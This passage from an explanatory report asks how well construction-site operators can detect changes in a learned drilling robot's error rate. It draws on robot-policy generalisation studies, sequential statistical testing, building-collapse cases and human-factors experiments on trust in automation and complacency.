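Fifty attempts also leave a wide margin of error. By the usual 95% standard, 30 successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 46% to 72%, and 50 successes in 50 don't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. A robot that failed 4% of the time, like the drilling robot at site B, would complete 50 attempts without a failure about one time in eight.

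A test of this size can show that one model can do a simulated task and another can't, but it is too small to show whether a robot's error rate differs between two sites. Because the test scenes matched the training scenes, it also provides little evidence of how either model would perform in a new place. The error rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. π0 failed 40% of the time if the task was to pick up the panel and 68% if it was to align it.

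### Real robots in changed surroundings

Testing the same policy in different surroundings is more informative. *X2Real* (2026) argues that a success rate averaged over a few fixed tasks is not enough to evaluate a general-purpose policy, because it doesn't measure how well the policy handles new objects and environments.

Sun and colleagues ran their rebar policy 150 times on a real arm with factory-produced bars, and it seated the bar in 137 of those runs (91.3%). In a separate test, they changed only the background and used the same six starting positions in each scene. The robot seated all six bars in a clean laboratory and 25 of 30 across five other scenes, including a construction laboratory. Four of the five failures came in the two hardest scenes, which had a marble backdrop and a heavy clutter of toys, tools and cables.

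The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are small. A robot that succeeded 83% of the time everywhere would still complete six out of six insertions about one time in three. The error rate also depends on whether retries are allowed. About a fifth of the insertions in the real-robot trials failed at the first attempt, and the robot had to back the bar out and try again. Counting only first attempts would raise the error rate from just under 9% to at least 20%.

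Liao and colleagues ran a much larger test, though on tabletop tasks instead of construction work. They fine-tuned π0 (trained the existing model further on their own demonstrations) and had a real arm pick up a block, set a cup upright and put a block in a pot. They combined 121 object positions with three table heights and three camera positions and tried every combination the arm could manage, 2,331 in all. They graded how far the robot got, with full marks for completing the task.

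The object's position affected performance most, the camera's position slightly less and the table's height least. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on how far each thing moved. The typical change was about 15 cm for the object, 75 cm for the camera and 2.5 cm for the table's height.

Two of their other findings matter more for building sites. First, the effects of separate changes roughly added up, so a robot is likely to make more errors at a site where the light, the ceiling and the camera angle are all new than at a site where only one of them is. Second, the policy did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it had trained on the same number of demonstrations at each. Even a developer who knows exactly what is in the training data therefore cannot work out the error rate from it. The full test of a single version of the policy took about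 39 hours, at about a minute per trial.

Other tests suggest which changes reduce performance most. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), one policy's performance fell least with distracting objects, more with a changed background and most with a changed object, and trials on real robots supported that order. Lighting may matter less than expected, since the policies in *RoboLab* succeeded 90–100% of the time in simulation despite shadows, shifts in colour and 500-fold changes in brightness.

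*RoboArena* (2025), which compared general-purpose policies on real robots at several institutions, lists the ability to work with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds among the policies' main strengths, but adds that much work remains before they are reliable. A policy can work from many viewpoints and still do worse from some of them, so this finding is compatible with the evidence on bumped cameras. The method in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* was designed to cope with viewpoint changes, but when a person held the camera, it averaged 43% success over simulated and real tasks, a drop of 15.6% from its result with fixed cameras.

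If these results carry over to drilling, a dim room may affect the error rate less than an operator fears, while a slightly displaced camera or an unfamiliar kind of ceiling may affect it more. An operator then couldn't reliably judge how much the error rate will change by how different a site looks. But drilling ceilings is very different from working on tabletops, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested their robots in dust.

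### Training for the new conditions

A robot may perform well at a new site if the conditions there fall within the range of its training. Sun and colleagues trained their policy on nine sizes of bar. In simulation, it succeeded 96.1% of the time on those sizes, 96.6% on new sizes within that range and 77.6% on sizes outside it. Broad training had little downside. On one size, the policy trained on all nine succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a policy trained only on that size.

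Fine-tuning on the new sizes recovered most of the loss outside the range, raising the success rate from 77.6% to between 90% and 93%. A policy trained on them from scratch levelled off at 81–85% and needed about six times as many training samples to reach 85%. This is good evidence that a policy can adapt to new conditions without starting again, but it all comes from simulation. The teacher was a second policy that was given the exact position of each bar, which is available in a simulator but normally not on a building site. A contractor would have to model the new conditions in a simulator or collect demonstrations on the real robot. Liao and colleagues' extra demonstrations had uneven results, which is a reason to test the outcome.

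Successful fine-tuning on site would also change the error rate that the operator is learning to expect. In the earlier calculation, after five shifts at site B, the operator expected 5.8 bad holes a shift when the true average was 8. If fine-tuning then halved the error rate, the true average would fall to 4, and the operator would go from trusting the robot too much to trusting it too little.

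## How much an operator can learn from watching the robot

An operator can adjust to a change in the robot's error rate only after seeing evidence of it, and evidence about rare errors builds up slowly. One way to estimate how slowly is to consider an ideal statistician who stays attentive, remembers every checked hole and weighs each result correctly. The statistician knows that the error rate is either 1% or 4% and only has to work out which. Real operators know less and make more mistakes, so the time the statistician needs is roughly the least a person could need with the same evidence.

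### What one shift can reveal

Suppose first that somebody measures all 200 holes, so every error is visible. A count of eight bad holes, the average at site B, is about 180 times as likely at an error rate of 4% as at 1%, which is nearly conclusive. A count of five is only about 2.5 times as likely at 4%. Still, if the statistician attributes any count of five or more to the higher rate and any smaller count to the lower rate, they will be wrong on fewer than one shift in ten at either site. One fully measured shift is therefore almost enough to tell the two rates apart, and two are more than enough.

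Few crews would measure every hole. Hilti's *The Possibilities and Limitations of Anchor Site Testing* gives minimum numbers of installed anchors to test, which for some purposes are 2.5% or 5% of the fixings and never fewer than three. For 200 fixings, that would be five or ten. These tests measure how well an anchor holds, not whether it is in the right place, but they suggest that ten checks in a shift of 200 holes would be a respectable effort.

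With ten checks per shift, the chance of finding no bad hole is 0.96^10, or 0.66, at site B and 0.99^10, or 0.90, at site A. A shift with no bad holes found is only about 1.4 times as likely at A as at B, so it should hardly change the statistician's mind. Three such shifts in a row will probably reassure an operator, but they would occur 29% of the time at site B.

Finding a bad hole is only slightly more informative. An operator who checks ten holes a shift would find at least one bad one on about a tenth of shifts at A and a third of shifts at B.

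### How many faultless holes rule out an error rate

If holes fail independently at a rate p, the chance that n checked holes are all good is (1 − p)^n. When that chance falls to 5%, a faultless run of n holes rules out p with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole hole. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the same reasoning for small medical trials in which no patient has yet had a side effect. They warn against inferring from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

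| Error rate to rule out | Faultless checks needed | Shifts at ten checks a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 4% | 74 | 8 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

An operator who wants to be confident that the robot isn't failing 4% of the time therefore needs eight shifts of checks with no bad holes. But even a robot that still fails only 1% of the time has a 52% chance of producing at least one bad hole in those 74 checks. One bad hole doesn't show that the failure rate has risen, but it means the operator needs 117 checks instead of 74 to rule out a 4% rate.

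The bottom row matters for rare but serious errors, such as drilling through a cable. Even if somebody inspected all 200 holes every shift, it would take 15 faultless shifts to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand.

These numbers also hold only if each check is independent of the others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, cautions that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Checks on a drilling robot are likely to be correlated too. Suppose the robot drills ten holes from each position on the floor, and its errors come from misjudging that position, so the ten holes are either all good or all bad. An operator then learns no more from checking all ten than from checking one. If the robot misjudges one position in 25, an operator who uses all ten of a shift's checks on a single position has a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Checking one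 hole at each of ten positions lowers that chance to 66%.

Developers also need many trials to measure a robot's error rate precisely, so the operator can't assume that they have already done so, let alone for the ceiling at site B. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy by the usual standards, and that difference is far larger in percentage points than the one between sites A and B.

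### Checking holes one at a time

Waiting for a faultless run is an inefficient way to tell a 4% error rate from a 1% one, because it ignores most of the information in a bad hole. Fixing the number of checks in advance uses the evidence better, but it takes about 260 holes to keep the chance of mistaking either rate for the other at 5%. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough can reduce the number of checks.

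Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test to reduce the number of inspections in factories. It uses a running score to judge whether the robot's rate of bad holes is 1% or 4%. A bad hole is four times as likely at 4% as at 1%, so it adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the score. A good hole is slightly less likely at 4% (0.96 against 0.99), so it subtracts 0.031. About 45 good holes cancel out one bad one.

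The score starts at zero. For a 5% chance of error each way, the statistician decides on 4% if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and on 1% if it falls to −2.94. Reaching the upper limit takes at least three bad holes, and three are enough if they come within the first 42 checks. If the first 96 holes are all good, the statistician decides on 1%.

The average length of the test depends on how fast the score drifts. If the true rate is 4%, each checked hole adds on average

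0.04 × 1.386 − 0.96 × 0.031 = 0.026

The test ends at a score of 2.94 in 95% of cases and −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final score is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the unrounded drift of 0.0259 per hole gives an average of 102 holes. *Wald-Kernel* (Teng and Ertin, 2015) gives this approximation for the test's average length. If the true rate is 1%, the score drifts down more slowly, and the test takes 160 holes on average.

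Both figures are slightly too low because they assume that the score stops exactly at a limit. In practice, the last bad hole usually pushes the score past the upper limit. With the limits above, the averages are nearer 120 and 165, but false alarms are also rarer than the 5% allowed.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. So an operator who checks ten holes a shift, and learns only whether each is good or bad, needs at least ten shifts on average to recognise site B's error rate with this much confidence. In ten shifts, which could easily be the whole job, the robot drills 2,000 holes, of which about 80 are bad.

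If somebody measured every hole as the robot drilled it, the same test would finish a little after the middle of the first shift, with about five bad holes in the ceiling. The difference comes entirely from how many results the statistician sees.

Roboticists have started to use this approach. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for comparing two learned policies. People relying on their own judgement tend to stop observing much sooner. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), participants felt confident about a robot's new reliability after a median of five to seven observations.

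### Changes that come without notice

The test above begins with the move to site B, so it suits an operator who knows that something may have changed. If a ladder knocks the camera during a job, the operator doesn't know when to start counting and so has to keep watch all the time. They may then raise a false alarm when a few bad holes happen to fall close together.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a stream of random numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. The rise is too small to see by eye. One standard method detected it after 60 more numbers. With a lower alarm threshold, the method would have detected the rise sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th number.

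The method in that example keeps the same kind of running score as Wald's test, but never lets it fall below zero. For the drilling robot, 4,000 holes from site A therefore wouldn't offset a cluster of bad ones at site B. A long good record doesn't take weeks to overturn, as it does with plain counting.

The detector cannot avoid the delay altogether, however. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper about errors in language models, explains a mathematical limit that also applies to drilled holes. Each observation after the change supplies some evidence on average, and the rarer false alarms have to be, the more evidence the detector must collect before it raises an alarm. The drilling operator collects very little, about 0.026 per checked hole. An operator who can tolerate halting the robot for a false alarm only once or twice a year must therefore accept a longer delay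 than the ten shifts needed after a known move.

A change can end before the operator notices it. If the knocked camera stays crooked for two shifts before a technician straightens it during routine maintenance, the operator will have checked 20 holes. There is a 44% chance that all 20 were good, even though the robot drilled about 16 bad holes in that time.

### Errors that stay hidden

Some errors are hidden failures, which are not apparent when they happen and are found only on inspection or later. The operator's ten checks a shift may provide no evidence about these errors, although we have assumed so far that a check can show whether a hole is good.

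On 10 July 2006, about 26 tons of concrete and hardware fell from the ceiling of a Boston road tunnel onto a car and killed a passenger. BTW Media puts the collapse about three and a half years after the road opened. Anchors glued into the concrete had held the ceiling up. The trade magazine ENR reported in *Jack Lemley* that proof tests had verified the anchors' short-term strength. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause of the collapse was an epoxy with poor creep resistance, which slowly deformed under constant load until several anchors pulled free.

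An earlier warning came in 1999, when displaced anchors were found in another of the project's tunnels. According to the NTSB, the company that supplied the epoxy failed to identify creep as the cause. The agency also criticised the Massachusetts Turnpike Authority for lacking a timely inspection programme, which it believed would probably have revealed the problem before the accident (WBUR, *MA Transport Secretary Responds*, 2007).

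The case of the wrong glue shows that a sound test can still miss the failure that matters. If every anchor passes a short pull test, repeating the test won't reveal whether the anchors will last 50 years or four. The comparison with a drilling robot is limited, though, because using the wrong glue is not a drilling error.

Workmanship can be just as hard to see. In January 2016, about nine tons of masonry fell when the brick outer wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh collapsed in a storm. The inquiry's report, quoted in The Construction Index's *Edinburgh school collapse revealed to have far reaching implications*, attributes the lack of injuries to "timing and luck". The Scottish Government's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review* gives the principal cause of the collapse as incorrectly installed wall ties, the metal pieces that connect an outer wall to the structure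 behind it. Bricks hide the ties as the wall goes up. Local authorities told the inquiry that they had found similar defects in a significant number of recently built schools across Scotland.

The inquiry also heard from two senior clerks of works, who inspect building work on a client's behalf. According to The Edinburgh Reporter's *The Cole Report blames poor workmanship for defects in Edinburgh schools* (2017), they described the quality of bricklaying as a constant problem that required continual inspection, and thought that paying bricklayers by the number of bricks laid was partly to blame. Counting bricks doesn't show whether the ties behind them are sound, and an operator who judges the drilling robot by how many holes it finishes likewise can't tell whether the holes were drilled properly.

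A drilling robot could produce several kinds of hidden failure. It might cut into a reinforcing bar, which no one can see once the anchor is in. That damage could go unnoticed for the life of the building unless the robot records the strike, as the ones in Frankfurt do. It might drill a hole slightly too wide, so that the anchor grips poorly but looks normal. Such an anchor might fail a proof test before the building opens, if it is one of the few tested. Or the robot might put a hole a centimetre out of place, which looks fine from the floor but would show up immediately with a tape measure. The pipe fitters will probably discover that mistake within weeks.

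Builders can remove some of this uncertainty by testing every anchor. Fast Fix Technology's *Site testing of anchors, when to test and why* (2018) notes that the eyebolts to which workers clip safety harnesses must all be tested. Testing every ordinary ceiling anchor would usually cost too much.

### Late results, new crews and moves between sites

A late result is much less useful to an operator than a prompt one, though still better than none. If the pipe fitters arrive three weeks after the robot has drilled the ceiling, their complaints come too late to change anything about a two-week job. The operator who ran the robot may also be at another site by then, and the complaints may go to an operator who never worked with it on that ceiling.

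Delay can even make the operator trust the robot more during its stay at the site where it does worse. In the earlier calculation with stays of five shifts at each site, the operator arrived at B expecting 3.6 bad holes a shift and left expecting 6.4. If the results arrive five shifts late and the operator takes them as a description of the robot's current work, they see B's results while the robot is at A, and A's better results while it is at B. They then arrive at B expecting 6.4 bad holes a shift and leave expecting 3.6, even though the true average there is still 8.

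An ideal statistician would avoid this mistake by recording each result with the site and date of the hole. Ordinary operators could do the same if complaints included those details. "The holes in the east corridor are off" is enough if somebody knows when the robot drilled there, but "Your robot keeps missing" includes neither a site nor a date.

Crew changes have a similar effect. If two operators split ten shifts at site B and each checks ten holes a shift, each sees 50 results. On average, two of those holes are bad, but about one operator in eight would see none. Together they have checked 100 holes, about the number the sequential test needs at best. Unless they write their results down or talk to each other, neither has enough evidence to decide.

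### What speeds up learning

The size of the change matters a great deal. The next table applies the same formula to robots whose error rate has risen from 1% to various levels, again with a 5% chance of error each way.

| New error rate | Average number of checks | Shifts at ten checks a shift | Shifts if somebody measures every hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 680 | 68 | 3.4 |
| 4% | about 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
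| 10% | about 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

An operator who makes ten checks a shift will therefore find it almost impossible to notice a doubled error rate, but can notice a tenfold increase in two shifts. This suggests checking where errors are most likely. In an earlier example, the robot's error rate at site B was 1% in plain concrete and 10% near dense reinforcement. An operator who had the structural drawings and checked only the holes near dense steel could detect a problem there within about two shifts, compared with ten shifts for random checks. The operator would still need to check some holes elsewhere, because a crooked camera affects plain concrete too.

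Operators can learn even more from near misses if they record each hole's error in millimetres with a tape measure, instead of only "good" or "bad". Suppose the tolerance is 10 mm to either side, and the robot's sideways errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. An error rate of 1% then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 mm. If a tilted camera moves every hole by 3.2 mm in the same direction, 4% of the holes will be out of tolerance. The measurements also reveal the displacement in holes that are still within tolerance, so the sequential test can detect it after about 8 measured holes instead of 100. Ten checks per work shift would be enough to notice the change in about a day.

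The advantage is smaller if the holes become more scattered without shifting to one side, because the test then needs about 44 measurements to detect the same rise to 4%. The advantage may disappear if the errors are isolated blunders. When an image model mistakes a stain for a drilling mark, the hole could be 20 cm away while its neighbours are all in the right place, so there are no near misses to learn from. A learned robot could fail in either way, and an operator can't know in advance which.

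Tests of learned robots show a similar benefit from finer measurements. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed comparisons of two policies on five simulated household tasks. The comparisons needed 1,280 runs in total with a pass-or-fail score, but 598 with a score that gave credit for partial progress. The saving on real robots was smaller, from 376 runs to 286. Quality engineers also have sampling plans based on measured values. Those in *Variables Sampling Plans* compare the distance between the average measurement and the tolerance limit with the spread of the measurements.

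Crews can also get more evidence from the same effort by pooling their results. If ten crews use robots with the same software and each checks ten holes a shift, they collect 100 results in one shift. That could reveal a faulty update almost immediately, but it wouldn't help with a fault in one machine. If nine robots fail at 1% and the tenth at 4%, the pooled rate is 1.3%, which would falsely reassure the tenth robot's operator. Pooling works only for results that share a cause, so each record needs to include the site, the machine and the software version.

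Finally, an operator can take into account what they already suspect about the error rate. The sequential test starts at zero if both error rates seem equally likely, but Teng and Ertin set the starting score according to how likely each rate is beforehand. Suppose the operator learns that site B has a new kind of ceiling, and past experience suggests that this makes a 4% error rate four times as likely as 1%. The score then starts at 1.386, as if the operator had already found one bad hole. Two bad holes in quick succession would now be enough to conclude that the rate is 4%, and the average number of checks at a true rate of 4% falls from about 100 to just under 60.

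This is a large saving for information that takes no effort to pass on, but it depends on having a good cue. The earlier evidence on lighting and camera positions suggests that a site's appearance may not be one.

### What no amount of attention would reveal in time

An attentive operator could notice a robot that jams, stops or drills in obviously wrong places. They could also detect a steady shift in position within a day or two if they record measurements, and a tenfold rise in the error rate within a few shifts. A rise from 1% to 4% in isolated, invisible errors is a borderline case. An operator making ten checks a shift would detect it only towards the end of a two-week job, but one measuring every hole would do so on the first day.

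Operators can't reliably detect other changes by watching the robot. With ten checks a shift, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take months to detect, and few robots stay at one site that long without a change in the work or the software. A fault that lasts for two shifts will often not show up in any of the checked holes. Watching more carefully doesn't help with errors that can't be seen until a wall is loaded or a ceiling has hung for three years.

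An operator who still trusts the robot after a week at site B may be judging the evidence well. Fifty checks there typically find two bad holes. After that result, even the ideal statistician, who began by considering the two error rates equally likely, would consider 4% less than four times as likely as 1%. An operator who arrived with good reason to expect 1% could see the same two bad holes and reasonably continue to expect it. Their trust would be about right given the evidence available to them, even though it was higher than the robot's performance warranted.

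## How people respond when a machine's reliability changes

An ideal statistician needs about 100 checked holes to recognise site B's error rate. People make up their minds much sooner, and several experiments have measured how accurately they judge. These experiments usually use a simulated robot or a program that gives advice, and the machine fails far more often than a contractor would accept from a drilling robot.

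### Noticing a change

In the virtual-reality experiment by Furuya and colleagues, 20 students watched a robot arm sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, at a rate of one object every four seconds. The arm sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of them correctly. When a participant felt they knew how accurate it was, they pressed a button, and from then on its accuracy either stayed the same or moved to one of the other two levels. The participant kept watching until they felt confident about its current accuracy, then reported whether the arm had improved, got worse or stayed the same.

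Participants were right in 66.7% of trials when the accuracy changed by 50 percentage points and in 47.9% when it changed by 25. When nothing had changed, they were right in only 36.1%, barely better than guessing among three answers, and reported a change in the other trials. The design may have encouraged these false reports, because the accuracy changed in most trials and participants probably came to expect it.

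The participants decided after a median of five to seven observations, which is very little evidence, and they seem to have used it poorly. Furuya and colleagues compare them with someone who simply counts successes. When the arm's success rate rose from 50% to 75%, a person who watched it handle six objects and reported an improvement after at least four successes would be right 83% of the time. The participants were right in 50% of those trials.

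That benchmark is too strict for trials without a change, since it requires an exact match, such as three successes in six at 50%, which happens only 31% of the time. A fairer comparison is with an observer who knows the starting level, treats all three final levels as equally likely and picks the most probable answer after six objects. Averaged over all nine combinations of levels, this observer would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% for the participants. That gap is large, although participants had to estimate the starting level and didn't know that there were three main levels.

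Participants who watched for longer were right more often. But people did not clearly watch for longer when the change was small, although small changes take more evidence to detect. For the drilling robot, the sequential test needs nearly seven times as many checks to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% as to detect a rise from 1% to 4%.

An operator who judged the robot's reliability after checking six holes at site B would have a 78% chance of seeing no bad ones. Operators might wait longer when errors are rare, but the experiment did not test this, because the arm failed at least a quarter of the time.

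### When the machine gets steadily better or worse

Operators need to notice a change in reliability and also adjust their trust in the right direction. In an online experiment, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada asked 98 people to judge whether a pattern of squares contained more blue or more orange. The split was 51 to 49 and the pattern stayed on screen for only 1.2 seconds, so participants had good reason to want the computer's recommendation. For 45 of them, the recommendation was always right in the first 50 trials, then became 10 percentage points less reliable in each block of 50 until it was right only half the time. The other 53 people had the same six blocks in reverse order. All participants rated their trust after every ten trials.

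Trust in the worsening aid fell after a delay, as the first-order equation predicts. But trust in the improving aid also fell, and kept falling even though the aid was perfect by the end. The equation allows trust to fall at first if people start out trusting a poor aid too much, but trust should start to rise once the aid's capability exceeds it.

One possible explanation is that participants received no feedback, so they could judge the aid only against their own impression of the colours. Suppose a participant could judge 70% of the patterns correctly without help. If the aid was right half the time, its answers would match the participant's on 50% of the patterns, and if it was perfect, they would match on 70%. The improvement would look much smaller than it was, and the perfect aid would seem to be wrong three times in ten. The researchers also found that trust followed reliability more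 closely when people were more confident in their own judgement. This fits the explanation, because people who are good at a task can better check the machine.

Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people who started with the perfect aid had no feedback either, and their trust rose slightly during that first block. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% reliable, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people should start using automation only when it is reasonably reliable, and suggest about 70% as a guide.

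This threshold is tentative because the researchers tried only two starting points for an improving aid and recruited the second group separately. People whose aid started at 70% also trusted it less in the first block than people whose aid started at 50%, which the aid's performance doesn't easily explain. The drilling robot gets 96% of its holes right even at site B, so by this standard an operator who began there should be able to regain trust at site A. But a contractor might regard 4% bad holes as terrible, and whether a machine seems "reasonably reliable" probably depends on what people expect of it.

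The participants at Dalhousie saw a recommendation on every trial, and those who started with the 50% aid still lost trust in it. Lee and See's suggestion that distrustful operators miss a machine's improvement because they stop using it therefore doesn't apply to them. Making a distrustful operator use the robot again may not be enough if they can't tell that its holes are good.

In the group whose aid improved, participants' accuracy rose along with the aid's, even as their trust fell. The researchers didn't measure reliance directly, but participants must have been following at least some of the advice despite their low trust, perhaps because they had so little other information.

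*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects people's trust in automation and their self-confidence when the automation's reliability changes. For the drilling operator, feedback would mean hearing which holes passed inspection as well as which failed. An operator who hears only about failures cannot tell that the robot has improved.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

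Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen earlier, first alone and then with a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of the 40 trials, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

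Other experiments have also found that trust falls more sharply than it builds. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch had 32 people take apart electric-vehicle batteries with a virtual cobot. Trust changed more strongly when it was falling than when it was building up.

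Failures move people's trust in a machine further than successes do, and much of this difference could arise without any bias against machines that fail. Under the delta rule, trust moves by a fixed share of the distance between its current level and the latest outcome. Suppose trust is at 74, a success counts as 100 and a failure counts as 0. The success is 26 points away and the failure is 74 points away, so the failure moves trust 2.8 times as far. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people with the 80% aid ended with an average trust of 74. In comparable trials across the three groups, a wrong recommendation moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as far as a correct one.

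This match isn't conclusive. Trust ended at 57 in the group with the 70% aid and at 82 in the group with the 90% aid, so the delta rule also predicts that failures should have lowered trust more in the second group and successes should have raised it less. But Yang and colleagues found that reliability didn't significantly affect the size of the adjustments. Guo and Yang's counting model also generally gave failures extra weight, even though it already makes surprising outcomes matter more. People seem to have some real bias toward weighting failures more heavily, but the raw difference between drops and rises in trust exaggerates it.

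When a robot rarely fails, a bad hole is much further from what the operator expects than a good hole is. If the operator expects 99% of holes to be good, it is 99 times as far. A sharp loss of trust after one bad hole may therefore be reasonable. It is an overreaction if the operator's expectation falls much further than the evidence supports, or doesn't recover during a long run of good holes.

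The evidence of bias is clearer in how people responded to consequences. When participants first picked the right picture and the aid then gave wrong advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust on average if their final answer was wrong, but only 3.7 if they kept their first choice. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Similarly, good advice raised trust more when it led a participant to correct a wrong answer than when it confirmed a right one.

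An operator might forgive a misplaced hole that they catch before anyone installs the anchor, but lose far more trust over an identical hole that delays the pipe fitters for a day. Both holes are equally good evidence of how accurately the robot drills, so a crew that repairs bad holes quickly and quietly could keep trusting the robot too much.

### When the failures happen

The same number of failures can have different effects depending on when they occur. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave people difficult robot-handling tasks that forced them to use the robot's autonomy, and varied when periods of low reliability occurred. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy, and how well they thought they had done.

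Surprisingly, participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This is hard to explain if trust follows what the machine does. One reason may be that people who share control with a robot can't always tell whether they or the robot made a mistake. For example, an operator who drives a drilling robot to each workstation may blame their own parking for a row of misplaced holes when the cause is a tilted camera. They would then lose confidence in themselves but not trust in the robot.

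Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that a trust rating taken only at the end of a run doesn't show how trust changed along the way and may give too much weight to the first and last events. An operator who lost confidence in the robot on Tuesday and regained it by Friday might give the same final rating as one who noticed nothing all week. The experiments that measured trust every trial or every ten trials avoid this problem, although asking people so often whether they trust a machine may make them pay more attention to its mistakes.

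### Complacency

Operators have to keep looking for errors in order to respond to them. Aviation researchers call the failure to keep looking complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote a NASA manual that defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that operators would become complacent more easily if a machine's reliability never changed, because they would form a fixed view of the machine early.

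To test this, researchers had 24 adults fly a simple computer simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch those that the software missed. The software always missed two of the 16 for some people and seven for others. For the rest, it alternated between missing two and missing seven every ten minutes.

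People with the variable software caught significantly more of the faults the software missed than people with the constant software did, from the second ten-minute block onwards. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant-software group stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-software group then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the variable-software group.

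*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When participants had to steer and manage the fuel as well as watch the gauges, how well they caught failures depended on whether the automation's reliability varied, and this difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently whether the reliability varied or not.

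One result from 1992 doesn't fit the trust model well. People whose software missed seven faults in 16 were no better at catching the missed faults than people whose software missed two. If people monitor a machine less when they trust it more, as in Muir and Moray's experiments, they should have monitored the worse software more closely. They may not have done so because they received feedback when they caught a fault, but a fault that both they and the software missed ended after ten seconds. Somebody who overlooked most failures would have had little reason to think the software was bad. This is only a guess, since the experiment measured detection and not trust, but the same thing could easily happen with holes that nobody measures.

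A more recent experiment also suggests that reliability has only a weak effect on monitoring. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the three, and they detected failures about equally well on each. They did worse when they had more to do. A person who knew the reliabilities and wanted to catch the most failures would probably have spent more time on the least reliable display.

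Participants in that experiment also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A drilling robot's needless stop is like a false alarm, and a hole it drills in the wrong place without stopping is like a miss. The operator would probably notice the needless stops more readily, even if the misplaced holes cost more. Their trust could then depend on how often the robot interrupts them instead of how well it drills.

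### Whether drift could keep operators alert

If variable reliability keeps people alert, a robot whose error rate drifts might be safer to supervise than one with a constant error rate, depending on what the operator can see. In the 1992 experiment, the number of failures switched between two and seven every ten minutes, and all of them appeared on a screen in front of the participant. The drilling robot's error rate rises by a slightly larger proportion, from 1% at site A to 4% at site B. But an operator who checks ten holes a shift finds an average of one bad hole in ten shifts at site A and four at site B, so from day to day the robot appears to work almost perfectly at both.

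To an operator who measures only some of the 200 holes drilled each shift, the robot's reliability can seem constant even though its error rate has quadrupled. Measuring every hole would show errors rising from about two a shift to about eight, which is much more like the condition in which reliability varied. Drift is therefore most likely to protect against complacency on sites where somebody already measures everything, and these sites need that protection least.

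How long reliability stays the same may matter too. The software's reliability in the experiment changed every ten minutes, so users had little time to settle into a routine, while an operator whose robot stays at one site for a month has plenty. Parasuraman and colleagues thought in 1992 that complacency could be a problem even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but the most reliable software they tested caught 87.5% of faults.

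The single-task finding may be more useful on a building site. The operator in Dubai had to drive the robot as well as watch it, which is closer to the version of the experiment where people had more than one task. A second person who only measured holes would probably catch more of the bad ones.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

An operator who notices an error also has to decide what to infer from it about the robot's other work. This is especially difficult with learned systems, which can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. For example, some learned policies coped with huge changes in brightness but not with a displaced wrist camera.

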